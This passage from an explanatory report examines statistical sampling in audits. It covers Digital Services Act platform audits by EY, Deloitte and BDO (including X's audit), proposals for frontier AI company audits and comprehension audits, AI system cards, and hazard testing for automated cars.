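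*Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) compared the sampling methods in the first audit reports and in the platforms' own risk assessments. It found that audit firms differed greatly in their methods and in how much their reports disclosed.

EY, which audited Google's platforms, Facebook, Instagram and several others, stated its sampling rule most clearly. If a population has more than 250 items, EY tests 25. If it has fewer, EY tests 10% of them, with a minimum of five. EY checks whether each item has the required attribute, such as whether a notice was answered correctly. If a sample of 25 turns up an exception, EY tests at least 15 more items.

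With the formula used for the health assistant, 25 random items with no exceptions give a 95% upper bound of 11.3% on the exception rate. One exception in 40 gives almost exactly the same bound, presumably by design. But an auditor who tests the extra 15 items only after finding an exception gives the company a second chance to pass. If the true rate were 11.3% and EY accepted a single exception followed by 15 clean items, the company would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, which lowers the confidence to about 92%.

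A bound of 11.3% on the failure rate can be good enough for a control that works the same way each time, such as software that sends a receipt to anyone who reports a post. It would be useless for severe medical failures. If clinicians read 25 of the health assistant's 995,000 remaining conversations and found no failures, about 112,000 of the 995,000 could still contain one.

Monetary unit sampling needs amounts, but auditors can divide cases into key items and a remainder without them. EY's reports therefore go too far in stating that other sampling approaches don't apply to populations without a quantity such as a monetary balance.

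The other firms disclosed less. KPMG, the auditor of TikTok, AliExpress and Amazon, mostly sampled at random and took larger samples where it saw more risk. Deloitte used both statistical and non-statistical sampling but did not identify the mathematical models behind its sample sizes or explain when it relied on judgement. It did give one sample size in its report on the fashion retailer Zalando, where it checked 16 notices against a 30-day limit for replying. If all 16 were on time and came from a large population, up to 17% of the notices could still have been late.

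Some platforms also use the two kinds of selection in their internal checks. According to Sekwenz and colleagues, Google reviews both random and flagged content. Snapchat takes a random sample every day, with a stated margin of error of 5 percentage points. TikTok looks for election misinformation in top-rated videos and around high-priority events, so its checks, unlike Snapchat's, can't be used to estimate how common violations are.

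Sekwenz and colleagues propose that auditors draw separate samples for separate risks and have at least two people classify each item, with a team of experts to settle disagreements. They also distinguish a sample of everything users upload, which shows what problems the platform receives, from a sample of what remains after moderation, which shows what its moderators missed. An auditor who samples only the posts still online can't tell whether moderators wrongly removed others.

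### The audits of X

The second audit of the social network X shows how an auditor can end up testing the riskiest matters least. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers 75 requirements over the period August 2024 to June 2025. BDO's conclusion was "positive" or "positive with comments" on 51. For another 14, X reported that no relevant event had occurred, so BDO checked only the design of X's processes. BDO gave no opinion on the remaining ten because the European Commission was already investigating X's compliance with them.

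Those ten include X's duties to assess and reduce the risks its service creates for society. BDO explains that it didn't have enough information about the Commission's reasons to identify all the risks or design suitable tests. But an open investigation is a strong reason to suspect a problem, and Article 10 calls for tests where there are reasonable doubts. A financial auditor would almost certainly test large invoices that a regulator was investigating.

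According to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, reported unfavourable findings on duties that were under active investigation. X then replaced FTI with BDO.

BDO's overall opinion was nevertheless "negative". It wrote that the opinion would have been "positive with comments" without the ten untested requirements, so it had found no breach in the other 65. Article 8 reserves "negative" for cases where the auditor concludes that the company has broken a duty, and requires an explanation when the auditor can't reach a conclusion. BDO gave the explanation but also used the "negative" label. A reader who sees only the label can't tell whether BDO found a violation or had too little evidence to reach a conclusion.

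The report also says little about sampling. An appendix titled "Test Procedures and Sampling Methodology" gives no sample sizes or selection method and refers to another appendix for the details. There, the entry on confirming receipt of users' reports defines "undue delay" as more than seven days. BDO inspected the process and an item whose description is blacked out, and concluded that X had complied. The public can't tell how many receipts that item covered.

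BDO rated the risk of every requirement it covered, but the table lists the same type of testing, "controls and substantive", for two duties with different levels of inherent risk. The risk was low for publishing contact details for the authorities and high for alerting the police to threats to life. BDO may have tested the second duty more thoroughly, but the table doesn't show whether it did.

### Proposals for auditing AI companies

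In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models. They define this as rigorous verification by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. The auditor would examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions.

They borrow openly from financial auditing. They want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation, and standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. X's change of auditor shows why such terms matter, whatever X's motive was. They also want auditors to be free to set their own measures and criteria instead of just validating the company's, which would give auditors more freedom than the EU regulation does.

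The paper's four AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an audit can support. At the lowest level, AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline. They recommend AAL-2, which gives the auditor more access and a broader view of the company, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

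These assurance levels are separate from the 95% confidence in the health assistant's audit. An auditor with excellent access might still read only 25 conversations. Even a very large sample proves little if the company has removed the worst conversations from the log. An audit report therefore needs to state both the assurance level and the upper bound.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend attaching conditions to every finding and automatically withdrawing the finding when those conditions no longer hold. For example, the conclusion about the health assistant holds only while the share of high-risk conversations stays within a limit.

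Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, come closest to selecting items the way financial auditors do. They worry that AI now writes most of the new code at the leading AI companies and that the people responsible no longer understand it. Under their proposal, an auditor picks a piece of research or engineering work, which they call a *contribution*, and questions the people behind it at short notice. Those people must explain the work without AI help, in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. Failing would pause any release that depends on the contribution until they fixed the problem.

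The auditor can choose contributions that are important or novel, or that show signs of careless review. One possible sign is a fall in reviewers' comments. In a study of public software projects, Bodkin and colleagues found that by June 2026 the number of comments human reviewers wrote per line had fallen to 36% of the early 2024 level on changes with detected AI use, and to 46% on other changes. They caution that such figures can guide an auditor but don't prove that anyone has stopped understanding the code.

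They want some of the audits to be random, either overall or within each department, so that the results can show trends. The auditor must hold the meeting for any contribution selected this way, but can skip it for other contributions if a first look suggests it isn't worthwhile. This is sensible, because the sample would no longer be random if the auditor could drop the cases that look fine.

Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if the responsible people would fail on 25% of contributions, 17 audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one failure (1 − 0.75^17). The calculation assumes that all 17 are random and independent. If the auditor chose ten for their risk and only seven at random, the seven alone would have an 87% chance of catching a failure. The other ten could raise that chance above 99%, but the increase can't be calculated without knowing how well the auditor spots bad work.

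Risk-based selection matters more when failures are less common. At a failure rate of 5%, 17 random audits would catch at least one failure only 58% of the time. If the auditor used the warning signs to pick contributions with a 15% failure rate, the chance would rise to 94%. Those 17 results would not be a reliable guide to the company's work in general, so Bodkin and colleagues want the auditor to report the risk-based and random audits separately.

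They do not combine the two groups into an estimate for the whole company. They have less need to, because every failure has its own consequence and repeated failures lead to stronger ones, such as suspending a department's authority to release anything. A company that doesn't hold the meeting in time faces the same restrictions as after a failure until it holds the meeting. Financial auditors have a similar rule for an invoice without paperwork.

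Nobody has tried comprehension audits at a leading AI company yet, but a trial is at least practical because Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to admitting independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. These audits would test what the staff understand, not how the system behaves, so a developer could understand the health assistant perfectly and still release it with the dosing weakness.

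### Developers' reports as audit evidence

AI developers publish *system cards*, which are reports on how they tested a model before release. An auditor can learn from a card which subjects the developer considered dangerous and which attacks worked. The card is weaker evidence about the failure rate, because the developer chose the tests and decided what to publish. An auditor also needs exact counts of tests and failures to calculate an upper bound on that rate, and Kaur found that developers rarely publish them.

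OpenAI's study of simulated deployment, by Williams and colleagues, compares a targeted test with a sample of real traffic. The results differed widely for some failures, and the researchers reported the two separately. They were trying to predict failure rates, not decide whether a model passed an audit, so they didn't need to set a tolerable number of failures.

An auditor couldn't add the two results, because the targeted prompts don't make up a complete group within the traffic. To use the financial method, OpenAI would first have to divide all the traffic in a fixed period into key items and a remainder. It has the data to do this, but an outside auditor would need access to the same logs, or at least a way to draw the sample and check that nothing was missing.

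### Known and unknown hazards in automated driving

Engineers who test automated cars have a similar problem, because they know only some of the situations in which a car may behave dangerously. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a camera works as designed but fails to recognise a pedestrian in low sun.

The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them. Engineers test the known hazards directly, on a track or in simulation. To find unknown ones, they can vary conditions at random in a simulator or drive long distances on ordinary roads. When they find a new hazard, they add it to the known ones and give it its own tests, much as an auditor who notices that failures in a sample share a feature makes the items with that feature a new group of key items.

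The two groups differ slightly from the auditor's, however. The auditor divides a fixed list into key items and a remainder and can count both, but nobody can count the unknown hazards on the road. Engineers have to rely on distance driven instead. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a car causes fewer than one death per 100 million kilometres takes about 300 million kilometres of representative driving without a death.

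Engineers have an advantage with known hazards because they can often measure how common each one is. Suppose another car cuts in sharply once every 1,000 kilometres, and the automated car fails to brake in 1 of every 10,000 realistic tests of that situation. The expected rate is one failure per 10 million kilometres, which engineers can compare with a limit for ordinary driving.

The health assistant's auditor could measure the dosing weakness in the same way, by sampling the 3,000 logged conversations that match it.
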